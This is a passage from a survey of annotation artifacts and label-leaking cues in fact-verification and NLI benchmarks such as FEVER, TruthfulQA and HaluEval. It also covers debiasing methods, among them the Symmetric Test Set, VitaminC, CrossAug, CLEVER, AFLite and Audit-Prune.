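Writers may need to know a scientific subject to make a true claim about it false in a plausible way. For *Check-COVID*, Wang, Harwood and colleagues (2023) had eight graduate students, half of them in the life sciences, write claims about COVID-19 based on news reports that cited journal articles. The students then altered each supported claim so that the cited article would refute it. Wang and colleagues knew about FEVER's bias and asked the students to avoid words like "cannot" and "no". For example, they suggested changing a claim that cloth masks offer much less protection than medical masks into a claim that cloth masks are "just as effective".

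The dataset has 1,504 claims. Annotators wrote most of them in their own words, and the rest are sentences from the news articles, altered in the refuted versions. The table gives the share of claims that contain "not" or "no".

| | REFUTE | NOT ENOUGH INFO | SUPPORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed claims | 419 | 392 | 371 |
| with "not" or "no" | 32% | 24% | 10% |
| Extracted claims | 85 | 103 | 134 |
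| with "not" or "no" | 35% | 19% | 13% |

Despite the instruction, the two words are about three times as common in refuted claims as in supported ones. They are a much less reliable cue than in FEVER, however. About 265 composed claims contain one of them, and only half of these are refuted, compared with a base rate of 35%. Guessing REFUTE for those claims and SUPPORT for all the others would give an accuracy of about 40%, 4 points higher than always guessing REFUTE.

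The cue is weaker partly because of how Wang and colleagues made the NOT ENOUGH INFO examples. They selected existing claims at random and paired each with a sentence from the right article that the annotators had not chosen as evidence. The claims in these examples therefore resemble a mixture of supported and refuted claims, and their share of "not" and "no" lies between those of the other two labels. At least for the composed claims, a claim's wording does little to predict this label.

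Wang and colleagues add that refuted claims were not clearly easier for their models to label than supported ones. This only weakly suggests that the models did not rely on the cue, because they also had the evidence as input. Refuted claims may require harder reasoning, which could hide any benefit from the wording. A claim-only classifier would have tested this more directly.

Check-COVID took its method from SciFact, an earlier dataset of 1,409 scientific claims. In the comparison of claim-only models described earlier, a word-frequency classifier beat random guessing by about 6 points on SciFact and almost 27 on ClimateCheck. The wording of SciFact's claims therefore seems to be a fairly weak clue to their labels. But the dataset is so small that a classifier might miss cues it would learn from a larger collection of similar claims.

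### Claims collected from fact-checking sites

Researchers can avoid writing habits of this kind by collecting existing claims instead of commissioning new ones. MultiFC takes its 36,534 claims from fact-checking websites and uses web search results as evidence. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues point out that in the original MultiFC experiments, models given only the claim could do better than models that also received the evidence.

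That result may reflect irrelevant evidence rather than strong cues in the claims. The evidence in MultiFC consists of search results, and no annotator marked which of them bear on the claim. If most of the results are irrelevant, they will distract a model even when the claim contains few cues to its label. A comparison with the evidence-based score therefore mainly tests the search results and the model's ability to use them, unlike a comparison with the majority baseline.

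Real-life claims can also contain cues, which come from how fact-checkers select claims rather than from a writing task. If a website mostly investigates rumors about a vaccine, the vaccine's name will be associated with false claims. Unlike the association with Innocent III, this one reflects the website's choices and may continue in new data. It could also reverse, for instance if the website began to confirm true statements about the same vaccine. A split by date would reveal such a change only if it happened between the training and test periods.

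Thorne, Glockner and colleagues warn that scraped claims may contain linguistic cues to whether they are true, which seems plausible if rumors and official statements use different language. Unlike "incapable of being", such a cue might be useful outside the dataset, but a system that relied on it would still be judging the claim by its style without checking the evidence.

In scraped datasets, the wording of the evidence can also reveal a claim's label. One dataset based on the fact-checking website Snopes takes its evidence from pages that Snopes articles link to. Some of these pages are secondary reports about the event, and Thorne, Glockner and colleagues warn that the language of these reports may reveal whether the claim is true. Ranking the phrases in the claims by LMI would not detect this. A researcher would have to rank the phrases in the evidence too, or train a classifier on the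 evidence alone.

### Text written by language models

Many recent benchmarks contain text written by a language model, often the false answers. Namjoo and colleagues applied the six-feature classifier they had used on TruthfulQA to thirteen other benchmarks. The features measure negation, hedging, length and word variety, and the classifier uses only the answer, hypothesis or claim.

They compare benchmarks by AUC because accuracy depends on how common each label is. AUC is the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect text in which the correct one scores higher. If two correct texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUC is 0.75. A classifier that has learned nothing gets about 0.5, however common each label is.

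| Benchmark | Text the classifier sees | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | answers | 94.4 | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | medical answers | 74.2 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | answers | 68.9 | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | hypotheses | 62.2 | 0.641 |
| SNLI | hypotheses | 55.8 | 0.591 |
| FEVER | claims | 54.8 | 0.578 |
| OpenBookQA | multiple-choice answers | 75.0 | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | questions | 61.8 | 0.525 |

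Accuracy alone would be misleading for OpenBookQA. The classifier is 75% accurate, but labeling every answer as incorrect would give the same accuracy, because three out of four answers are incorrect. BoolQ's AUC of 0.525 is consistent with the weak claim-only results for AmbiFC, whose claims come from BoolQ's questions.

The two highest AUCs are for benchmarks in which a model wrote the false answers. In HaluEval QA, the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Removing the features for length and word variety lowers the AUC from 0.973 to 0.544, while removing the negation features barely changes it. MedHallu pairs the conclusion of a medical article with a false answer. Word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710 there, so the other features must contribute to the full AUC of 0.821.

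If people wrote all the correct answers in a benchmark and a model wrote all the false ones, the classifier may be detecting who wrote the text. Any stylistic difference between the two sets of answers becomes a cue for the label, even if it has nothing to do with truth. Having the same writer produce both the correct and false answers would remove this particular problem.

Other benchmarks that reuse these examples can contain the same cues. HaluBench, a test for systems that detect false statements by language models, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA and keeps their original labels. The six features alone reach an AUC of 0.971 on those examples.

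Telling a model to write naturally does not seem to be enough to remove stylistic cues. Namjoo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write a true and a false answer to each of 131 ordinary factual questions and instructed it not to think about negation, hedging or length. A six-feature classifier trained on TruthfulQA picked the true answer in 59.5% of the pairs, slightly more than chance would explain. When trained on a version of TruthfulQA with weaker cues, the classifier picked the true answer in 67.9%. The same model wrote both answers, so its true and false answers must differ somewhat in style.

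### The same cue in opposite directions

Text written by people can leak labels as much as text written by models, as TruthfulQA's AUC of 0.715 suggests. The main cue in TruthfulQA is negation, which indicates a correct answer. The word "no" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The questions are about common misconceptions, so the truth is often that nothing happens or that there is no such thing. A model that learned from FEVER to associate negation with falsehood would do worse on TruthfulQA if it relied on that association.

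Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation may be appropriate in these answers. The association would then come from the choice of questions, not from careless writing. A classifier can still use it to beat chance without seeing the questions.

FEVER's AUC of 0.578 is low for a dataset with well-known cues. For the same two labels, the six features give an accuracy of 54.8%, while BERT reaches 79.1% from the claims alone. The features thus account for only about a sixth of BERT's advantage over guessing. One likely reason is that the audit's list of negation words includes "not", "never" and "nothing" but leaves out "only", "unable", "incapable" and "failed", which FEVER's annotators often used in refuted claims.

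The researchers tried adding thirteen words, including "unable", "incapable" and "fails", and AUC changed by less than 0.0002. But they ran this test on TruthfulQA, whose writers mostly used plain negations, and the same addition might make a large difference for FEVER. They note that a low AUC puts a limit only on the leakage these features can capture. FEVER is a good example of how much leakage a fixed set of features can miss.

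### Why length and hedging escape a bigram list

By contrast, LMI can find a phrase like "incapable being" that no one thought to look for, but it can miss a difference in length that makes a dataset almost trivial to solve.

LMI can miss a difference in length between correct and false answers, as HaluEval QA's averages show. Correct answers average 2.3 words, or 1.3 bigrams, and false answers average 11.2 words, or 10.2 bigrams. The benchmark has equal numbers of each, so about 89% of all bigrams occur in false answers. If the two kinds of answer differed only in length and used all phrases at the same rate, every bigram would have 89% of its occurrences in false answers, the same as the base rate counted in bigrams. The ratio p(l|w)/p(l) would then be 1 and every bigram's LMI would be zero, although a classifier could label most answers correctly by counting words.

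If the base rate were instead calculated from the number of answers, it would be 50%. Nearly every common bigram would then look like a strong cue for a false answer, and the list would not show that length was the cause.

Hedging is hard to see in a bigram ranking for a different reason. A writer can hedge with "often", "typically", "probably", "likely" or "may", and each of these can appear next to many different words, so the ranking splits hedging across many rare bigrams, much as the Czech prefix "ne-" split negation across many verbs. The hedging rate in the six-feature audit counts all these words together. Hedging mattered little in TruthfulQA, where leaving out this rate lowered AUC by only 0.007.

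LMI can reveal hedging if the researcher replaces every hedging word with the same tag before counting, so that all of them contribute to one entry in the ranking. Length needs a separate check, and comparing the average word count for each label is usually enough to find a gap as large as HaluEval's.

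## Test sets and training methods that cancel the cues

The wording of a claim can't predict its label if the same claim appears equally often with each label. Researchers can arrange this by keeping the claim and changing the evidence. Schuster and colleagues built a test set for FEVER this way, and others have since used the idea to make training data. Other methods change how a model learns from the biased data, or delete the examples with the strongest cues.

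### The Symmetric Test Set

Each group in the Symmetric Test Set starts with a claim and its evidence from FEVER's development set. Schuster and colleagues then wrote a second claim and second evidence that state a contrary fact but have the same relation to each other. Swapping the evidence between the two claims produces two more pairs, both with the opposite label. One group is about Aristotle (evidence shortened):

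| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle spent time in Athens. | He joined Plato's Academy in Athens and remained until he was 37. | SUPPORTS |
| Aristotle did not visit Athens. | He missed the chance to join the Academy and never visited Athens. | SUPPORTS |
| Aristotle spent time in Athens. | He missed the chance to join the Academy and never visited Athens. | REFUTES |
| Aristotle did not visit Athens. | He joined Plato's Academy in Athens and remained until he was 37. | REFUTES |

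"Did not" occurs once with each label, so p(l|w) is 0.5. This probability is also 0.5 for every other phrase in the claims, whatever its length, because each claim appears once with each label. The base rate p(l) is 0.5 too, so the ratio inside the LMI logarithm is 1 and every LMI score is zero. Each piece of evidence also appears once with each label, so phrases in the evidence are balanced as well.

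The pairing doesn't remove shortcuts that use both the claim and the evidence. In another group, the actor Tim Roth is English in the original claim and evidence and American in the new ones. A program that only checked whether the nationalities matched would label all four pairs correctly.

The full set has 956 pairs, four for each of 239 originals. Schuster and colleagues picked the originals (99 SUPPORTS and 140 REFUTES) at random from those that NSMN, the leading FEVER system, had labeled correctly. Two people labeled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the dataset in 94% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.88.

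The table shows the accuracy of three models trained on FEVER, all of which were given both the claim and the evidence. ESIM stands for Enhanced Sequential Inference Model.

| Model | FEVER development pairs | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 |

The models scored 23 to 28 points lower, although the new sentences use the same vocabulary and the models were given the evidence. They evidently still relied on the wording of the claim.

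The three models did not ignore the evidence completely, however, because they did much better than a claim-only classifier would. The generated pairs seem to be the 717 that remain after removing the originals. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists 379 SUPPORTS and 338 REFUTES pairs for its copy of the set, which are exactly the numbers left over. Without the originals, the set is no longer perfectly balanced, because each FEVER claim appears only once, with the opposite of its FEVER label. A cue that gave the right answer in FEVER therefore gives the wrong one here. A claim-only classifier that labels 79% of the original claims correctly in FEVER would get 21% of them right in this set, along with half of the new claims, or about 40% overall.

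Some of the drop may also come from the third label, NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is always wrong on this test set but which a model trained on all of FEVER can still predict. In *CrossAug*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2021) trained BERT with three labels and got 58.8% on the Symmetric set. Xu and colleagues used nearly the same settings but left out the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, and got 72.1%. Many of BERT's errors may therefore have been NOT ENOUGH INFO predictions rather than confident answers based on a cue.

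Choosing originals that NSMN labeled correctly probably makes the test harder than choosing them at random would. Those claims are more likely to contain cues that point to the right label, and the cues become misleading when the label changes.

The changed facts may also cause some errors, because a model that learned in pretraining that Tim Roth is English may give too little weight to evidence that he is American. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since ESIM, which used GloVe embeddings and was not pretrained on Wikipedia articles as BERT was, lost almost as many points as BERT.

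Stronger models lose less accuracy between FEVER and the Symmetric set. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) trained a large version of ALBERT on FEVER, and it scored 96.5% on FEVER and 87.1% on the Symmetric set. The Symmetric set has two versions, which *IBADR* (2023) reports separately, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

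*Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out that ordinary five-fold cross-validation on the set separates a claim from its partner four times in five. A method that relies on a claim's surface wording could then train on "founded in 1971" and be tested on "founded in 1991", which has the opposite label. Keeping each group in one fold would prevent this, but the published data doesn't mark which claims belong together. Matching claims by word overlap recovered partners for only 228 of the 316 rows in that study.

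### Giving exceptions more weight

Schuster and colleagues considered a symmetric training set too expensive to write, so they tried to balance the existing one by giving some claims more weight. Claim i gets a weight of 1 + α_i, where α_i is positive. The bias of phrase w_j towards label c is then

b_j^c = Σ_i (1 + α_i) · [w_j in claim i] · [y_i = c] / Σ_i (1 + α_i) · [w_j in claim i]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. With every α at zero, this is the share of claims containing w_j that carry label c, which is almost the conditional label probability. The method chooses the weights that minimize

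Σ_j max_c b_j^c + λ‖α‖²

For each phrase, the maximum is the share of its most common label, so lowering it makes the label distribution more even. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training multiplies the loss on claim i by 1 + α_i.

In the invented dataset, "did not" occurs in 166 REFUTES claims and 34 SUPPORTS claims. Each of the 34 SUPPORTS claims would need a weight of about 4.9 to balance the two labels. But reweighting those claims would also change the label shares of the other bigrams they contain, so the method has to find all the weights together.

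Xu and colleagues describe re-weighting as using LMI to find suspicious phrases and reducing the weight of claims that contain them. But the re-weighting formulas cover every phrase, don't use LMI, and increase the weight of claims that go against a phrase's usual label.

In FEVER, the weights flattened the cues almost completely:

| Bigram | REFUTES share before | REFUTES share after | LMI before (millionths) | LMI after (millionths) |
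|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1,478 | 144 |
| yet to | 0.90 | 0.33 | 721 | 30 |
| only ever | 0.86 | 0.31 | 526 | 9 |
| to be | 0.50 | 0.30 | 438 | 8 |

The target is a share of one third for each label, rather than the label's base rate. "To be" has a REFUTES share of 0.30 and its LMI is still positive, so the base rate of REFUTES in that calculation must be below 0.30, and the phrases remain very weak cues for REFUTES.

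The effect on accuracy was much smaller. BERT gained 3.3 points on the generated pairs, rising to 61.6%, and lost 1.6 points on FEVER's development pairs. ESIM gained 3.4 points and lost 4.8. Some loss on FEVER is expected, because its development claims contain the same cues. One likely reason for the small gains is that balancing single phrases leaves combinations of phrases unbalanced. Giving 34 exceptions five times the weight also helps a model less than training it on five times as many different exceptions.

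Other methods use a claim-only model to find the biased examples, so nobody has to specify what a cue looks like. In a product of experts, the claim-only model and the main model each assign probabilities to the labels, and training multiplies these and rescales the products to add up to 1. If the claim-only model gives REFUTES a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives it 0.5, the combined probability is 0.9. If REFUTES is correct, the error is small and the main model learns little from the example. If SUPPORTS is correct, the main model would have to give it a probability of 0.9 just to raise its combined probability to 0.5, and the evidence is the most obvious basis for doing so. At test time, researchers use the main model alone.

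*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports that a product of experts improved BERT by 9.8 points on the Symmetric set. A related method, which gives less weight to examples that the claim-only model predicts well, improved it by 7.5 points. When Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison, the product of experts gained 6.5 points, about twice as much as re-weighting, and did not lower accuracy on FEVER.

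### Training on evidence that changes the answer

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay collected contrasting evidence with less effort by using Wikipedia's edit history. For their dataset, VitaminC, a classifier selected about 305,000 edited sentences, and annotators found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. Writers then wrote two claims for each edit where possible, one supported by the old sentence and one by the new. For example, one article said that spayed animals tend to gain weight until an editor changed it to call this a superstition. The two claims were "Spayed animals gain weight" and "Weight gain in spayed animals is a superstitious myth."

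This produced 325,724 pairs. The researchers added another 163,180 by altering FEVER evidence in the same way as for the Symmetric set. They also asked writers not to copy exact phrases or numbers from the evidence, to make word overlap less useful as a shortcut.

A claim-only classifier scored 50% on the part based on real edits, the same as always guessing SUPPORTS. Each claim there is paired with one sentence that supports it and one that refutes it or leaves it open, so no classifier that sees only the claim can be right more than half the time. The claims may still contain telltale phrases, but these no longer help the classifier.

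The table shows how the large ALBERT performed after training on different data. The Adversarial set contains claims that participants in a FEVER competition wrote to fool FEVER-trained models. The last column gives the percentage of FEVER claims for which the model changed its answer when given contrasting evidence.

| Training data | FEVER | Symmetric | Adversarial | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
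| FEVER | 96.5 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| FEVER and MultiNLI | 96.8 | 89.8 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1 | 94.8 | 80.9 | 90.9 |

A smaller ALBERT improved even more in the last column, from 56% to 86%. The gain on the Symmetric set comes partly from training on similar examples, because a third of VitaminC was made by the same method. The 8-point gain on the Adversarial set is better evidence of a general improvement. With the training set fixed at 100,000 pairs, accuracy on both test sets rose with the share of pairs from VitaminC, so more data alone doesn't explain the gains.

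Lee and colleagues automated the process with CrossAug. It uses BART, a text-generating model, to turn a supported claim into a false one. In their example, "over 30 days" becomes "less than 10 days" in a claim about how long filming took. The program then looks for the original words in the evidence and makes the same substitution there. Pairing each claim with each version of the evidence gives four pairs, as in the Symmetric set. CrossAug changes the evidence only if the two claims differ by at most three words, because longer replacements often produce nonsense.

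With CrossAug, BERT's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 68.9% on the Symmetric set and fell from 86.2% to 85.3% on FEVER. Most of the gain came from the altered evidence, which alone raised Symmetric accuracy to 67.1%, compared with 61.0% for the new claims alone. This is expected if the cues are the problem, since altered evidence gives an existing claim a second label. Paraphrasing claims or swapping their words made almost no difference on the Symmetric set.

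CrossAug's training pairs also closely resemble the Symmetric test pairs. CrossAug gained less on other data, with 2.1 points on the Adversarial set and 3.4 on FoolMeTwice, where the product of experts gained 5.9.

### Subtracting the claim's own effect

Xu and colleagues remove the bias after training. Their method, CLEVER, trains one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone. It then subtracts the claim-only model's output from the other model's output:

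O_u = O_c,e − O_c

The method is called counterfactual because the claim-only output estimates what the model would have predicted without evidence. Subtracting this estimate should leave the effect of the evidence.

In one CLEVER example, the claim and the evidence both list states that allow execution by electric chair, but one list includes Idaho where the other has Virginia. The correct label is REFUTES. The model gave SUPPORTS a probability of 0.89 with the evidence and 0.98 from the claim alone. Subtracting the claim-only probabilities leaves −0.09 for SUPPORTS and +0.09 for REFUTES, so CLEVER correctly answers REFUTES. With two labels, this rule chooses whichever label becomes more likely when the evidence is added.

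The next table compares the debiasing methods, all applied to BERT. The first two columns are from Lee and colleagues, who trained with three labels, and the last is from Xu and colleagues, who trained with two.

| Method | FEVER, three labels | Symmetric, three labels | Symmetric, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.2 | 58.8 | 72.1 |
| Re-weighting | 85.6 | 61.9 | 73.4 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 65.3 | 76.4 |
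| CrossAug | 85.3 | 68.9 | 78.9 |
| CLEVER | – | – | 84.7 |

CLEVER also raised accuracy on the Adversarial set from 61.9% to 68.3%. Its highest score, 90.2%, was on a set of FEVER claims that a claim-only model had labeled incorrectly. That score is less impressive than it looks because, with two labels, always giving the opposite of the claim-only model's answer would score 100% on the set, and subtraction pushes predictions toward that opposite answer.

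Subtraction can also make a correct answer wrong. If the claim-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 and the full model gives it 0.95, CLEVER chooses the other label. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with claims that contain no obvious bias, where subtraction removes useful information. Their main comparison doesn't include ordinary FEVER claims, where such errors would be most visible.

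### Deleting predictable examples

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studies AFLite, an algorithm that deletes examples a simple classifier can predict. AFLite doesn't need a list of cues.

1. Train a language model on a small sample of the data, set that sample aside, and use the model to convert each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
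3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, provided they exceed a threshold, and repeat until too few examples exceed it or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

The table shows accuracy on SNLI before and after filtering with RoBERTa, which reduced the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000.

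| | Full SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| BERT, hypothesis only | 71.5 | 48.4 |
| People | 88.1 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random 92,000 pairs, so the smaller training set explains only a little of its drop. But the hypothesis-only score is still well above a third, so the filter weakened the cues without removing them all.

Training on filtered data can improve a model. Training RoBERTa on the 182,000 pairs kept by a milder filter raised its accuracy from 88.4% to 94.1% on examples where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from the premise. Accuracy on two related kinds of example rose from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Accuracy on most other test sets changed by only a point or two.

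The 10-point drop in human performance suggests that AFLite removes more than just examples with shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may also remove examples that are simply easy. It could also concentrate labeling errors, because wrong labels are hard to predict. If 5% of SNLI's labels were wrong and AFLite kept all of those examples, they would make up 30% of the filtered data.

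Low scores on a filtered test set are harder to interpret when the filter uses a stronger model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), most models scored 80% to 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% after AFLite had filtered it with a large version of the language model DeBERTa. Such low scores could mean that the models depend on artifacts, or that the filter kept mainly examples that similar models get wrong.

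### Pruning with named features

Audit-Prune, the cleaning method of Namjoo and colleagues, removes only specified cues. It works on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer and uses their six surface features, such as the number of negation words and the length. At each step, it fits a logistic classifier and scores pair i by

b_i = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δz_i,f|

Here β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f, and Δz_i,f is the standardized difference between the pair's two answers. The sum includes a feature only if the difference has the same direction as in the dataset as a whole. Correct answers in TruthfulQA contain more negation on average, so negation raises a pair's score only if the pair's correct answer has more of it. The algorithm deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats this until AUC falls to a chosen limit. It then tries restoring deleted pairs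 and keeps any that do not push AUC over the limit.

With a limit of 0.53, Audit-Prune reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476. AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and the six-feature classifier's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. A version that scored the pairs only once, without refitting, could not get AUC below 0.583. When AFLite kept the same number of pairs, AUC was 0.603. That comparison favors Audit-Prune because the test uses the same six features that guided its deletions.

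Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the features of a correct TruthfulQA answer. They then trained nine text classifiers on either the full or the pruned dataset and tested how often each picked the true answer. Five did significantly better when trained on the pruned dataset. One based on Llama 3.2 rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below chance, and one based on SmolLM2 rose from 42.7% to 63.4%. Training on 476 randomly chosen pairs did not produce these gains. On 131 naturally written pairs, pruning made no significant difference for any of the nine classifiers.

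### What deletion costs

Gururangan and colleagues observed that deleting contradictions with "no" makes the word a cue for the other labels. Deleting just enough claims is hard, as the invented dataset shows. "Did not" would be neutral if 20% of its occurrences were in REFUTES claims, the same share as in the data as a whole. With 34 SUPPORTS claims containing the phrase, only about 8 REFUTES claims could stay, so a curator would have to delete 158 of the 166. Deleting all 166 would make "did not" a perfect cue for SUPPORTS. The 158 deleted claims also contain about 1,400 other bigram occurrences, and removing those changes the label shares of other phrases.

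Audit-Prune reduces this risk by refitting after each deletion, but only for its six features. A cue outside those six could become stronger without affecting the AUC. A researcher could check for this by re-ranking the phrases by LMI after pruning.

Filtering also removes real language. Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing discards useful knowledge, and the same objection applies to filtering. In TruthfulQA, pruning tends to remove pairs whose correct answer contains a negation, even when the answer needs the negation. An advantage of deletion is that people have already checked the text that remains, whereas new claims and evidence need new checks.

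For claim verification, adding evidence that reverses a claim's verdict avoids most of these drawbacks, because a curator can keep all 200 claims that contain "did not". This method is harder to apply to TruthfulQA, because a second text can't change whether an answer about a superstition is true.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest using models with few or no training examples from a dataset, which limits their exposure to its cues.

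### Debiasing language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has increasingly targeted models' failure to use evidence, whether they rely instead on the claim's wording or on memory. Deng and colleagues train language models with a method called REAL, which presents the same claim with and without its supporting evidence. They report that the models' answers depend more on the evidence, with no loss of fact-checking performance.

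This pairing teaches a model to notice missing evidence, but it doesn't alone cancel a cue that separates SUPPORTS from REFUTES. A model could learn to answer NOT ENOUGH INFO when evidence is missing and still base its verdict on "did not" in the claim when evidence is present. VitaminC's pairs rule this out because the same claim can be supported by one piece of evidence and refuted by another.

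*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) tests models on FEVER by swapping the evidence while keeping the claim. It compares classifiers that read different parts of a model's internal representation of the text. Classifiers with access to the claim reached about 84% accuracy but tended to keep their original answers after the swap. In another run, with a model trained from scratch, a classifier that read the whole text followed the new evidence 97.2% of the time. The swap therefore shows whether a classifier's answers depend on the evidence, which high accuracy alone does not.

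In NLI, *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) avoids learning from labeled sentences by generating an image of the premise and checking the hypothesis against it. To measure bias, the paper replaced the premises with uninformative ones. RoBERTa still scored 23.3 points higher on SNLI's Easy hypotheses than on the Hard ones. The image-based systems stayed close to chance on the Hard hypotheses and showed no strong bias, although one tended to answer "neutral" when a hypothesis mentioned thoughts or intentions, which an image cannot show.

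Older approaches also remain in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* applies the product of experts to NLI. *MuPlon* (2025) treats noise and bias in claim-verification data as a confounder, a hidden influence on both the input and the label, and tries to remove its effect.

When a model relies on evidence to check a claim, its accuracy also depends on how well the search system finds that evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replacing the retrieved passages with the annotators' evidence raised the accuracy of language models by 14 to 22 points.
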